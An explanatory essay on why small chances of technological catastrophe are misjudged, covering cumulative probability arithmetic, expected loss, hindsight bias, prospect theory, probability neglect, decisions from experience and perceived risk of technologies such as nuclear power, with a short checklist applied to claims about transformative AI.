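# Why small chances of technological catastrophe are neglected, and how to judge them

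## Two ways to get a small chance of disaster wrong

Some technologies can, very rarely, fail catastrophically, meaning that the loss is too large to absorb or reverse. A reactor core might melt, or a spacecraft might break up with its crew aboard. Risk analysts call these low-probability, high-consequence events, and economists often call them tail events, after the thin ends of a probability distribution. The losses range from one vehicle and its crew to human extinction. Most of the careful research on how people judge unlikely losses concerns smaller ones, such as floods, car crashes and sums of money in a laboratory, because researchers can count or stage them.

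People who fund, run or regulate a dangerous technology often hear that its worst failure is too unlikely to matter, and sometimes that is true. Testing the claim takes a little arithmetic. It also requires distinguishing between believing the wrong probability and responding badly to the right one, since the two mistakes look alike to an observer.

### A chance per what?

A probability of disaster refers to some amount of exposure, such as one flight, a year of operation, or a person's whole life, and the same danger produces very different figures depending on which is chosen. If the chance of disaster in one flight or one year is p, the chance of getting through n of them safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a chance of 1 in 1,000 each year becomes about 4.9% over 50 years.

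| Chance per year | Per day | Over 30 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0027% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00027% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000027% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

When the answer is small, multiplying p by n gives nearly the same result, but the shortcut fails for larger risks. A 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 39% chance of at least one flood over 50 years, not 50%. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) breaks down the probabilities for that period as 60% for no flood, 31% for one, 8% for two and 1% for three or more. Multiplication gives the average number of floods, 0.5, which is higher than the chance of at least one flood because it counts every flood when there are two or more.

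It often helps to convert a chance per use into the average wait for a disaster. If each flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing the vehicle, a daily launch would lose one in about 274 years on average. The physicist Richard Feynman rounded this to 300 years in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, when he asked why NASA's managers believed the 1 in 100,000 figure for the Space Shuttle. Because the wait is only an average, the loss could come on the first flight, and the chance of at least one loss in 100,000 flights is 63%.

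These conversions assume that p stays the same and that uses are independent. Real systems often violate these assumptions because designers fix faults, operators cut maintenance, and a flaw in one unit is often present in every unit of the same design. The conversions are still worth doing as a first pass.

The choice of unit can also determine what people do. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million in the United States of the 1970s ended in a fatal accident, and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. A seat belt looks pointless on any one trip. But for an American who made 800 trips a year for 50 years, or 40,000 trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 33%. Public officials, who considered all the country's trips (some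 163 billion a year), could be certain that many people would die. Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists and officials were each partly justified.

They then tried the two framings on 79 people, most of them students. Of those who read the single-trip figures, 10% expected to change their use of belts, while 39% of those who read the lifetime figures expected to wear them more. But the first group also read a statement that belts were unnecessary, and the second a statement that they were important, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the figures. The experiment also measured only intentions, not actual belt use. Better evidence comes from Chaudhry and colleagues, who ran six experiments in which choices had real stakes. Telling people the chance of at least one loss over a longer period led more of them to pay for protection, and the effect held up when they chose repeatedly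 and saw what happened each time.

So a speaker can make the same risk look negligible or alarming, without changing any facts, by choosing the period it covers. An honest speaker uses the period that fits the decision, which for a house with a 30-year mortgage is closer to 30 years than to one.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. American negligence law uses it as a test of reasonable care. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

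Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment around a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, ice or a loose boat could lodge under the bridge, dam the river and flood the bank, doing $1,000,000 of damage. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, so hiring one is worth the money only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%. At 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and at 15% it is $150,000. Of the 76 students who took part, 14 put the chance at exactly 5% and 11 at exactly 15%, and neither answer seems unreasonable given the evidence they heard.

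A well-known weakness of expected loss is that it treats very different dangers as equal. In a farm management game that Slovic and colleagues describe, a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980 and a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500 both had an expected loss of $495, but the smaller loss meant a bad season and the larger one would cost the player the farm. Someone who can survive a loss and try again has good reason to think in averages. That reason weakens as the loss approaches everything they have, so expected loss is a starting point for judging catastrophes but not a complete rule.

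### The wrong number and the wrong weight

Misestimating a risk means being wrong about how likely it is, either by thinking the chance is small when it isn't or by thinking the event is much more likely than it is. Misweighting a risk means having a fair idea of the chance but acting as though it were something else. One form of misweighting is dismissal, which means treating a small but real probability of catastrophe as zero. The opposite form is treating that probability as close to certainty.

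In *The Psychology of Tail Events*, the economist Nicholas Barberis distinguishes overestimating a small chance from overweighting it. A person first judges how probable an event is, which is a matter of belief, and then gives it some weight in choosing, which is a matter of preference. Someone might judge an event with a true chance of 0.001 to have a chance of 0.002, and then give it more weight than 0.002 when deciding. Barberis notes that people commonly conflate the two steps. He also thinks that overestimating is plainly a mistake, while it is less clear that overweighting is one.

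Misestimating a small chance of disaster and giving it the wrong weight need different remedies. Better data can correct a bad estimate, but it won't help a manager who already accepts the estimate and ignores it. Slovic and colleagues applied a version of this point to nuclear power in the 1970s. They believed that its critics reacted strongly because the critics thought a catastrophic accident was quite probable. If so, critics and engineers disagreed about the probability itself, and lecturing the critics on how to weigh small probabilities would not have addressed that disagreement.

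Behaviour alone rarely shows which mistake someone is making. A householder who pays extra for a policy with a low deductible may overestimate the chance of a claim, or may know the odds and care a great deal about the bad case. Barberis points out that telling these apart requires reliable data on what people believe, and such data are scarce.

### Too little fear, and too much

People err in both directions when they judge small chances of loss. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had subjects bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some subjects bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss. The experimenters then raised the loss to $40, which made the expected loss at 1% 40 cents. A similar split lasted through 50 rounds,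 so an average bid would describe hardly any of the subjects. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same pattern in an experiment with larger stakes and very small probabilities, where many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

Dismissal shows up clearly in the farm game, where insurance against each hazard cost $500, just above the expected loss. Some 73% of players insured against the frequent small loss, but only 33% insured against the rare one that would take the farm. Standard insurance theory predicts the reverse. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest that people may reasonably choose not to look into the true probability of a rare event because finding it out takes time and effort.

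Estimates of small chances can also be too high or too low. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. But Barberis observes that before the 2008 financial crisis, most people seem to have thought such a severe collapse highly improbable. He suggests that both errors arise because people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall one, so they overestimate rare disasters that are memorable and underestimate those with no recent example.

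In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term for reacting to how bad an outcome is while paying little attention to how likely it is. He gives the example of someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing $900, and the same $100 to remove a risk a hundred times smaller. Sunstein says the habit can lead to indifference as well as to costly overreaction. Showing that a particular danger is neglected or exaggerated therefore takes evidence about that danger, not just psychology.

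### What an outcome proves

What happened next is the most tempting evidence of how likely a disaster was, but it is unreliable. Kamin and Rachlinski gave some of their students the bridge problem as a planning decision, before any flood, and 24% wanted to hire the operator. Others heard almost the same testimony presented as a lawsuit, after the city had declined to hire one and the river had flooded, and 57% said the city should have hired one. This second group also estimated a higher chance of a flood. Half of them had heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask jurors to imagine other outcomes, but the warning made no detectable difference.

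This was one small study of students who decided alone. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the planners may have been too relaxed, rather than the jurors too harsh, because nobody knows the true chance of a flood in an invented city. They call that possibility "a foresight bias". The experiment does show that knowing the result changes the judgment.

Knowing how a decision turned out also affects how people rate it, a tendency called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, studied it with medical choices and gambles. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical part with 692 people online. Participants rated the same decision roughly one standard deviation higher when it turned out well, and the effect appeared even among those who said that outcomes should not count.

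If the yearly chance of a flood really was 5%, the city was right by Hand's formula to save its money, even though it would still flood about one year in twenty. A city that ignored a 30% chance and had a dry winter was lucky.

Wittlin argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can still be real evidence of a bad decision, and a simple calculation supports her. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 per use and another at 1 in 100,000, and an observer has no reason to prefer either. If the next use ends in disaster, the observer should favour the first analyst by 1,000 to 1, because a disaster was 1,000 times as likely on that analyst's estimate. A hundred safe uses in a row would favour the second by less than 3 to 1. So a single disaster can discredit a low estimate, while a short run of safe uses barely supports one. Whether the people in charge could have known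 better beforehand is a separate question.

To tell whether people neglected a risk, we have to look at what they did before the outcome. Signs of neglect include discarding a warning, making no estimate, and keeping an estimate that the available data contradicted. Feynman found signs of all three at NASA. But each sign has to be interpreted with care. In the bridge story, the city's own disaster preparedness commission recommends in a memorandum that the city consider a winter operator. The bridge would be unattended whether officials filed the memorandum unread or read it, put the chance of a flood at 5% and decided against an operator, but only in the first case would they have neglected the risk. Data that seem to contradict an estimate can also be disputed. A retired dock inspector testifies that boats broke loose four or five times in his 40 years, but then cannot recall the occasions.

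Low spending on protection is weaker evidence than any of these. Chaudhry and colleagues cite an official estimate that only 17% of the residents hit hardest by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Neglect probably explains much of the lack of coverage, but we can't tell from the figure alone which households never thought about floods and which did but found the premium too high.

### What to ask

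These difficulties are greatest for technologies without a history, such as transformative AI, which is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect of that size, so a claim that transformative AI has a small chance of causing catastrophe cannot be based on a count of past accidents.

Anyone who says a catastrophe is too unlikely to matter should be able to answer the following questions. They are in this order because there is little point in arguing over a decision rule for a probability that nobody has calculated.

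1. Over what exposure is the chance small, and would you act the same way if someone restated it for a lifetime, or for everyone at risk?
2. Does anything apart from the probability make this technology feel safe, such as long familiarity with it?
3. How did the analysts reach their figure? Which sequences of failure did they list, and which safeguards did they assume would not fail together?
4. Does the figure agree with the record of accidents and near misses (events that could have ended in disaster but did not), for this technology or for others like it?
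5. How likely is it that the analysis is mistaken, and how large might the chance be in that case?
6. What rule takes you from this chance and this loss to a decision, and does it still make sense if nobody can reverse the loss?
7. Who inside the organisation disagreed, and what became of their warnings?
8. Who gains if everyone accepts a low figure, and who bears the loss if it is wrong?

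## How people weigh small probabilities

Two-thirds of the players in the farm game left the farm uninsured against the rare hazard, even though they had read the exact odds. Other people, told of a far smaller chance of harm, offer to pay many times the expected loss to eliminate it. Psychologists have no single theory that covers both reactions, but which one appears seems to depend a good deal on how vivid the outcome is and on whether the person has read about the risk or lived with it.

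### What a 1% chance weighs

Economists who model such choices usually start from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It assumes that people multiply the value of each possible outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. The experimenter states the odds and then works out the weight from what people choose. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted this formula to choices about losing money:

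w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d), with d = 0.69

Here p is the stated probability, and d determines how far the weight differs from p. If d were 1, the weight would equal p. For a 1% chance and d = 0.69, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.9931. Their sum, 1.0348, raised to the power 1/0.69, is 1.0508, and 0.0417 divided by 1.0508 is 0.0397. So a 1% chance of a loss affects a decision about as much as a 4% chance would if people weighted losses by their stated probabilities.

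| Stated chance of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.84% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.86 |

When probabilities are small, each tenfold fall roughly doubles the exaggeration, so a one-in-a-million chance would get a weight 72 times its actual probability. There is little reason to trust that figure, because Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which excludes even the 1% row.

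Their data at 1% are also limited. The subjects were 25 graduate students who received a flat $25 for taking part and gambled with imaginary money. The median subject treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14. The expected losses were $2 and $4. The fitted model, which also allows for each further dollar lost mattering slightly less, implies about $5 and $10, so it correctly predicts answers above the expected losses but only roughly matches the amounts. Most subjects were cautious about small chances of loss, but three of the 25 usually preferred to take the gamble.

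The broader findings of prospect theory have held up well. In one of the 1979 questions, 83% of people preferred losing 5 Israeli pounds for certain to a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000, even though the expected loss was the same. IPS News' *the science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020) reports that when more than 4,000 people in 19 countries were asked the 1979 questions again, the original tendencies reappeared on 16 of the 17 questions. But many of those questions concern ordinary odds, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, and they provide little evidence of how people treat a chance of 1 in 100,000.

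Kahneman and Tversky did not claim to have a curve for chances that small. They remarked in 1979 that people simplify a choice by discarding extremely unlikely outcomes, so a highly unlikely event is either ignored or overweighted. In 1992 they repeated that very small probabilities "can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Prospect theory has no rule for predicting whether people will ignore or overweight such an event, and for a catastrophe this is what we would most like to know.

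The formula also assumes that a weight depends on the probability alone, which may not be true. In some experiments, people facing a small chance of a loss avoided the gamble when the loss was small but took it when the loss was large, so high stakes may not make people careful. Other researchers changed the estimated shape of the curve by changing which probabilities they showed people. The curve is probably better thought of as a summary of behaviour in one kind of experiment than as a fixed property of the mind.

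### Probability neglect

Sunstein attributes probability neglect mainly to strong emotion. His best-known evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people answered the same question about a $20 penalty. Some read that the chance was 1% and others that it was 99%. These were the median answers:

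| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are close to the weighting curve, which would give 79 cents and $18.90. The answers about the shock are far from it, since a chance 99 times as large raised the price by only 43%. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the curve bends more sharply for outcomes that stir strong feelings. Sunstein goes further and reads the answers as probability neglect, in which people don't weight the probability at all.

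Sunstein ran his own test on 83 University of Chicago law students, using a question modelled on a real decision about arsenic in drinking water. He asked each student the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk, which was 1 in 1,000,000 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half the students also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a repeat of the test at Harvard Law School. If people paid in proportion to the risk, the last column of this table of average answers would be 10 in every row.

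| Students and description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, gruesome | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, gruesome | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

All the ratios are well below 10, and they are lower still when the description is gruesome. The second finding is much less secure than the first. At Chicago, the tenfold rise in risk significantly raised what students would pay, but the difference between the plain and gruesome versions was not statistically significant, as Sunstein acknowledges. The Harvard groups were tiny, and one had only 13 students. The answer sheet may also have lowered the ratios. Students ticked an amount between $0 and "$800 or more", so anyone who valued removing the smaller risk at $100 could not indicate that removing the larger one was worth $1,000.

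Sunstein and Zeckhauser also claim that people may put almost the same value on removing either of two dreadful risks, even when one is 20 or more times as likely as the other. None of the experiments they describe used a ratio of 20. The shock study used a ratio of 99 and is consistent with the claim, but the shock was imaginary. The arsenic studies used ratios no higher than 10. The figure of 20 is better read as an illustration of how large the effect could be than as a measurement.

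People are often insensitive to small probabilities even without gruesome descriptions. Sunstein cites work by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of the three risks, and a chance of 1 in 1,000,000 means little to most people when they have nothing to compare it with. But people can remain insensitive even when they can compare. In a study of serious road injuries, people who considered both reductions would pay only 20% more to cut the risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, when three times as much would have been proportionate. Many people may not even look for the probability. In an experiment Sunstein mentions, participants making hypothetical management decisions rarely asked for it.

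These are all survey answers, and Sunstein notes that real markets may do better, because a few buyers who notice the difference between two risks can move a price even when most buyers don't notice it. He also describes studies in which visual aids, or comparisons with familiar risks, made people more sensitive to probability.

### How well the emotional explanation holds up

The shock study came from the same paper as an experiment with a pleasant outcome, which later researchers could not reproduce. In the original version, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. When both were certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when the chance of either was 1%, 70% did. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with 7,218 people and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when the chance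 was 1%. In August 2026, FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, listed this as the only repeat of the paper and recorded it as a failure. The shock experiment therefore seems never to have had a large direct replication. The failure of the kiss study lowers the confidence anyone should have in the shock study, a small study from the same paper built on the same idea, but doesn't refute it.

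McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. People may ignore the probability because they can't combine it with the outcome. It is easy to calculate 1% of $20, but much less clear what 1% of an electric shock would be.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, tested that explanation on 82 students at the University of Basel. The students first stated how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as fever, insomnia and memory loss. They then chose between pairs of medicines, each with some chance of one side effect, and between pairs of gambles in which their own prices replaced the side effects. For example, a student who would pay 15 francs to avoid a fever might face a 15% chance of fever in one task and a 15% chance of losing 15 francs in the other. Anyone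 who simply weighted these prices by their probabilities should have chosen alike in both tasks, but the students made the matching choice only 55% of the time, barely above chance. Showing half of the students the money value beside each side effect made no difference, which counts against the explanation from McGraw and colleagues.

Suter and colleagues also asked which rule best described each student's choices. For money, it was usually prospect theory. For side effects, many more students fitted the minimax rule, under which a person ignores the probabilities and picks the option with the milder worst outcome. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 76% of participants appeared to follow that rule for side effects, while 73% followed an expected-value strategy for money.

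These medicines were imaginary, but *Money does not stink* reports an experiment with real consequences, in which people risked either smelling an unpleasant odour or losing the amount they would have paid to avoid it. They were less sensitive to the probability of the odour than to the probability of losing money. Together, *Money does not stink* and the Basel study make a fair case that people handle probabilities differently when the outcome isn't money. It is less clear whether the strength of the emotion is the reason, and whether the effect is as large as the shock study suggested. The evidence that people barely distinguish one tiny chance from another is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

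### The threshold of concern

Probability neglect of this sort leads people to spend too much on unlikely dangers, so it doesn't explain why they dismiss others. The usual explanation is that people have a threshold of concern, a probability below which they treat a danger as though it could not happen. Slovic and colleagues proposed such a threshold in *Preference for Insuring Against Probable Small Losses* (1977), after offering people insurance against drawing a losing ball from an urn. As they made the loss rarer and larger, keeping the expected loss the same, fewer people bought insurance. A more realistic farming game gave the same result. Slovic and colleagues thought that a threshold kept people from using their limited time and capacity for worry on every remote possibility.

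A threshold would explain the split bids that McClelland and colleagues found at a chance of 1%. People who bid nothing would have a threshold above 1%, while those who bid far too much would have one below it and so overweight the chance, as prospect theory describes. Since everyone in that experiment faced the same stated chance, the threshold must differ between people, or perhaps between occasions. A small change in how a danger is presented could therefore move someone straight from paying nothing to paying too much.

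Sunstein describes this as people sorting risks into two categories, "safe" and "unsafe". They will pay a lot to move a risk from "unsafe" to "safe" but much less to reduce it within a category, so a cut from 0.01 to zero appeals to them far more than a cut from 0.04 to 0.03. In the arsenic experiments, every student was paying to eliminate a risk completely. If they valued reaching "safe", it is not surprising that the size of the initial risk mattered so little, and the gruesome description may have had little to do with that result.

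For an individual, ignoring chances below a threshold isn't necessarily foolish, but it causes trouble when the threshold is applied to one exposure at a time. Suppose a plant manager judges probabilities correctly and ignores any hazard with a yearly chance below 1 in 1,000. The manager will ignore a hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 2,000 every year, although the chance that it strikes at least once in 50 years is about 2.5%. If the plant has 20 independent hazards of that size, the manager will ignore all of them, although the chance that at least one strikes in a given year is about 1%, ten times the threshold.

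Small chances also add up across people. Sunstein accepts that someone might reasonably ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk to themselves, but a regulator responsible for 200 million people who each face that risk should expect 400 of them to suffer the harm. Anyone defending a rule for ignoring very small chances would have to specify what it applies to, a problem philosophers have discussed at length.

### Learning from experience

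In nearly all of these studies, the experimenter told people the probability. But people learn most of what they know about everyday dangers by being exposed to them, and psychologists have found that learning this way affects their choices. They call choices based on stated probabilities "decisions from description" and choices based on exposure "decisions from experience".

In 2003, Barron and Erev studied decisions from experience by having people choose between two unmarked buttons hundreds of times, showing them the payoff after each press but never telling them the odds. Their choices suggested that they gave rare outcomes less weight than the probabilities warranted, the reverse of what prospect theory would predict if they had read a description of the odds.

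Hertwig and colleagues (2004) told half of their participants the odds of two options in writing. The other half learned about the options by turning over cards from two decks on a screen, as many as they liked, before making a single choice that counted. In one problem, participants chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled the decks.

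The obvious reason is that the samplers stopped early. They typically turned over about 15 cards in all, or seven or eight from each deck. Someone who draws seven cards from the risky deck has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. People who never see it are responding sensibly to their sample rather than underweighting the chance of a loss.

The effect is stronger for rarer events. Suppose a hazard strikes in 1% of trials, and each person in a large group goes through 50 trials. As with the 1% yearly flood over 50 years, about 60% of them never experience it, 31% experience it once and 9% more than once. If everyone estimates the risk from their own record alone, the first group concludes that it is zero, and the second that it is 2%. Nobody can get the right answer, because 1% of 50 trials is half an event. The average of all the estimates is still exactly 1%, so the group as a whole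 is not biased, even though most of its members think there is no risk. A person would need 299 trials to have a 95% chance of experiencing the hazard at least once.

Psychologists call this sampling error, a way of misestimating a risk. True underweighting would mean that people saw the rare event about as often as its probability implies but still gave it too little weight when they chose. To separate the two, researchers can fix the sample so that a 1% outcome turns up exactly once in every 100 cards.

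In a 2018 meta-analysis, Wulff and colleagues examined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people in experiments where participants sampled outcomes before choosing. They found a reliable gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience. The biggest cause was that people looked at too few cases, so sampling error explains much of what the early experiments found. But a gap remained in studies that had practically eliminated sampling error. There were also signs of a real difference in how people weighted probabilities when they chose between a risky option and a safe one. Many decisions about technology involve this kind of choice, such as whether to launch or wait.

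Sampling error can't account for all of Barron and Erev's results either, since almost anyone who presses a button hundreds of times will see an outcome that has a 10% chance on each press. People may rely on a handful of trials that come to mind, often recent ones. A 1% event has about a 90% chance of being absent from the last ten trials, however long the full record is. Insurance sales seem consistent with this. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake cover rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as the memory fades. But Wulff and colleagues found that the extra weight given to recent draws depended on whether people could choose when to stop sampling, so recency is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

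Experience does not always make people complacent. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* sets out a model in which people judge an action by imagining how it might turn out, and extreme outcomes are more likely to come to mind. It applies the model to decisions from both description and experience. If the model is right, a person who has lived through a disaster may give it too much weight for years, while a colleague in the same job who has not lived through one gives it none.

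### Operators and the public

If these findings apply directly to dangerous technologies, we would expect operators to be too relaxed and the public too worried, with each side thinking the other unreasonable. Operators learn about a system from experience, mostly of it working properly. The public learns about it from descriptions, and newspapers seldom report on a power station's normal operation.

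The sampling half of this argument depends very little on psychology. Imagine 1,000 operators who each carry out 1,000 runs of a process, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident on each run. About 905 operators will finish their careers without an accident, while the public will have about 100 accidents to read about. Neither a typical operator's record nor the accident reports reveal the rate. Finding it requires counting both accidents and runs across all the operators.

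The other half of the argument is weaker. Descriptions don't reliably alarm people, as the farm game shows. Operators learn from manuals, accident reports and simulated emergencies as well as from doing the job. They also see near misses, which can either worry or reassure them. And the public has plenty of uneventful experience of cars and aircraft.

These experiments also differ from decisions in a real control room. Participants are mostly students playing for small sums, and a "rare" event often has a chance of 10% or 1%, whereas engineers quote chances of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The trials are independent and the odds stay fixed, while a real plant ages and its staff change. Participants who draw the worst card can also keep playing. In a real catastrophe, the people with the most instructive experience may die, so the survivors' experience can make the technology seem safer than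 it is.

So it is reasonable to expect long safe service to lead to overconfidence, and to give less weight to an operator's personal record when the hazard is rare. The experiments can't show how large the effect is in any particular industry, but they offer some hope of correcting it. Chaudhry and colleagues found that framing risk over a longer period kept working after people had seen how their choices turned out, so a good description of a risk can still influence people after a run of uneventful experience.

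## What makes a technology feel dangerous or safe

Two technologies can be equally likely to kill someone, yet one can feel more dangerous than the other. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers told the American public that nuclear power was much safer than driving, but many people still opposed it. These opponents may have misjudged the chance of being killed, or they may have cared about something that the estimates left out. The study of perceived risk grew out of attempts to find out which.

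### Chosen and imposed risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer what risks people will accept from the risks they already live with. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefit and danger by trial and error. After comparing death rates with benefits in dollars, he concluded that the public would accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as electric power. He also thought acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from a technology twice as useful.

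Starr called this work approximate, but many people who cited it left that out. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalyzed his data and found little support for the numbers. The curve for involuntary risks had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. Without that point, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with a power of 1.8. Curves with such different slopes cross somewhere, so the ratio between them depends on where you measure it and isn't fixed at 1,000. The benefit figures were uncertain too. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person a year, and Otway and Cohen reached $100 by another reasonable method.

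Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure mattered a good deal. They doubted the method because accident records show how many people died, but not what the survivors believed about the danger, and people can hardly accept a risk they don't know about.

### Asking people to rate risks

In 1978 the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues directly asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants ranked the list by the risk of dying, gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Others did the same for benefits. Everyone then judged whether each risk was acceptable. About half the judgments were that the activity should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with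 Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance.

Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

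Many of these ratings were correlated across the 30 items. Factor analysis, a method for summarizing such patterns with a few underlying scores, showed that two scores could reproduce most of this one. Slovic's later review, *Perception of risk* (1987), made them widely known as "dread risk" and "unknown risk". A technology scores high on dread risk if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and high on unknown risk if it is new and its harms are delayed and poorly understood.

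Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 risks had changed little since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and two factors again accounted for most of the variation. These are some of the average ratings:

| Technology or activity | Perceived risk | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dread (1–7) |
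|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

People rated nuclear power worse than X-rays on every scale in the table, although both involve radiation. But these scales don't fully determine how risky people think something is. People rated smoking much riskier than flying, even though they dreaded it less and thought it easier to control.

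There is only weak evidence that people fear whatever is unfamiliar. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, reported that perceived risk followed dread closely and the unknown factor hardly at all. In the 2013 data, less familiar items tended to get slightly lower risk ratings. Nuclear power was an outlier on the unknown factor in 1978 and had fallen to tenth out of 30 by 2013, but only handguns had a higher perceived risk.

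The two factors are less distinct than their names suggest. Involuntariness was associated almost entirely with the unknown factor in 1978, but about equally with both factors in 2013. Both samples were small, and the analysis used averages for each technology, so it can't show how any one person forms a judgment. It also can't show that dread causes people to rate a risk as high, since ratings of dread and risk may partly measure the same feeling.

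### Nuclear power and the disastrous year

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, extended the ratings to students, members of a business club and 15 professional risk assessors. League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 items, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. Yet all four groups gave it much the same ratings on the nine scales. The experts agreed that it was an involuntary, dreaded and potentially catastrophic risk, but they didn't count those qualities when they judged how risky it was. Their risk ratings closely followed technical estimates of annual deaths, which seems to be what they meant by "risk".

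Lay ratings followed the death estimates only loosely. To find out why, the psychologists asked people how many deaths each technology would cause in an average year, and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, done for the US government in the 1970s, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about 2 million to 1 in a year with 100 reactors running. The comparison is slightly unfair to the public, because "prompt" deaths exclude cancers that appear years later.

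At those odds, though, even a much larger accident would add little to the expected loss. An accident that killed 3,300 people would add 0.00165 expected deaths a year, and one that killed 100,000 would add 0.05, or one death every 20 years. So people who feared nuclear power and thought an accident would kill 100,000 must have doubted the odds or thought a mass disaster much worse than the same number of separate deaths, and some probably did both. Reactor calculations can't settle how much worse a mass disaster is, because that depends on people's values.

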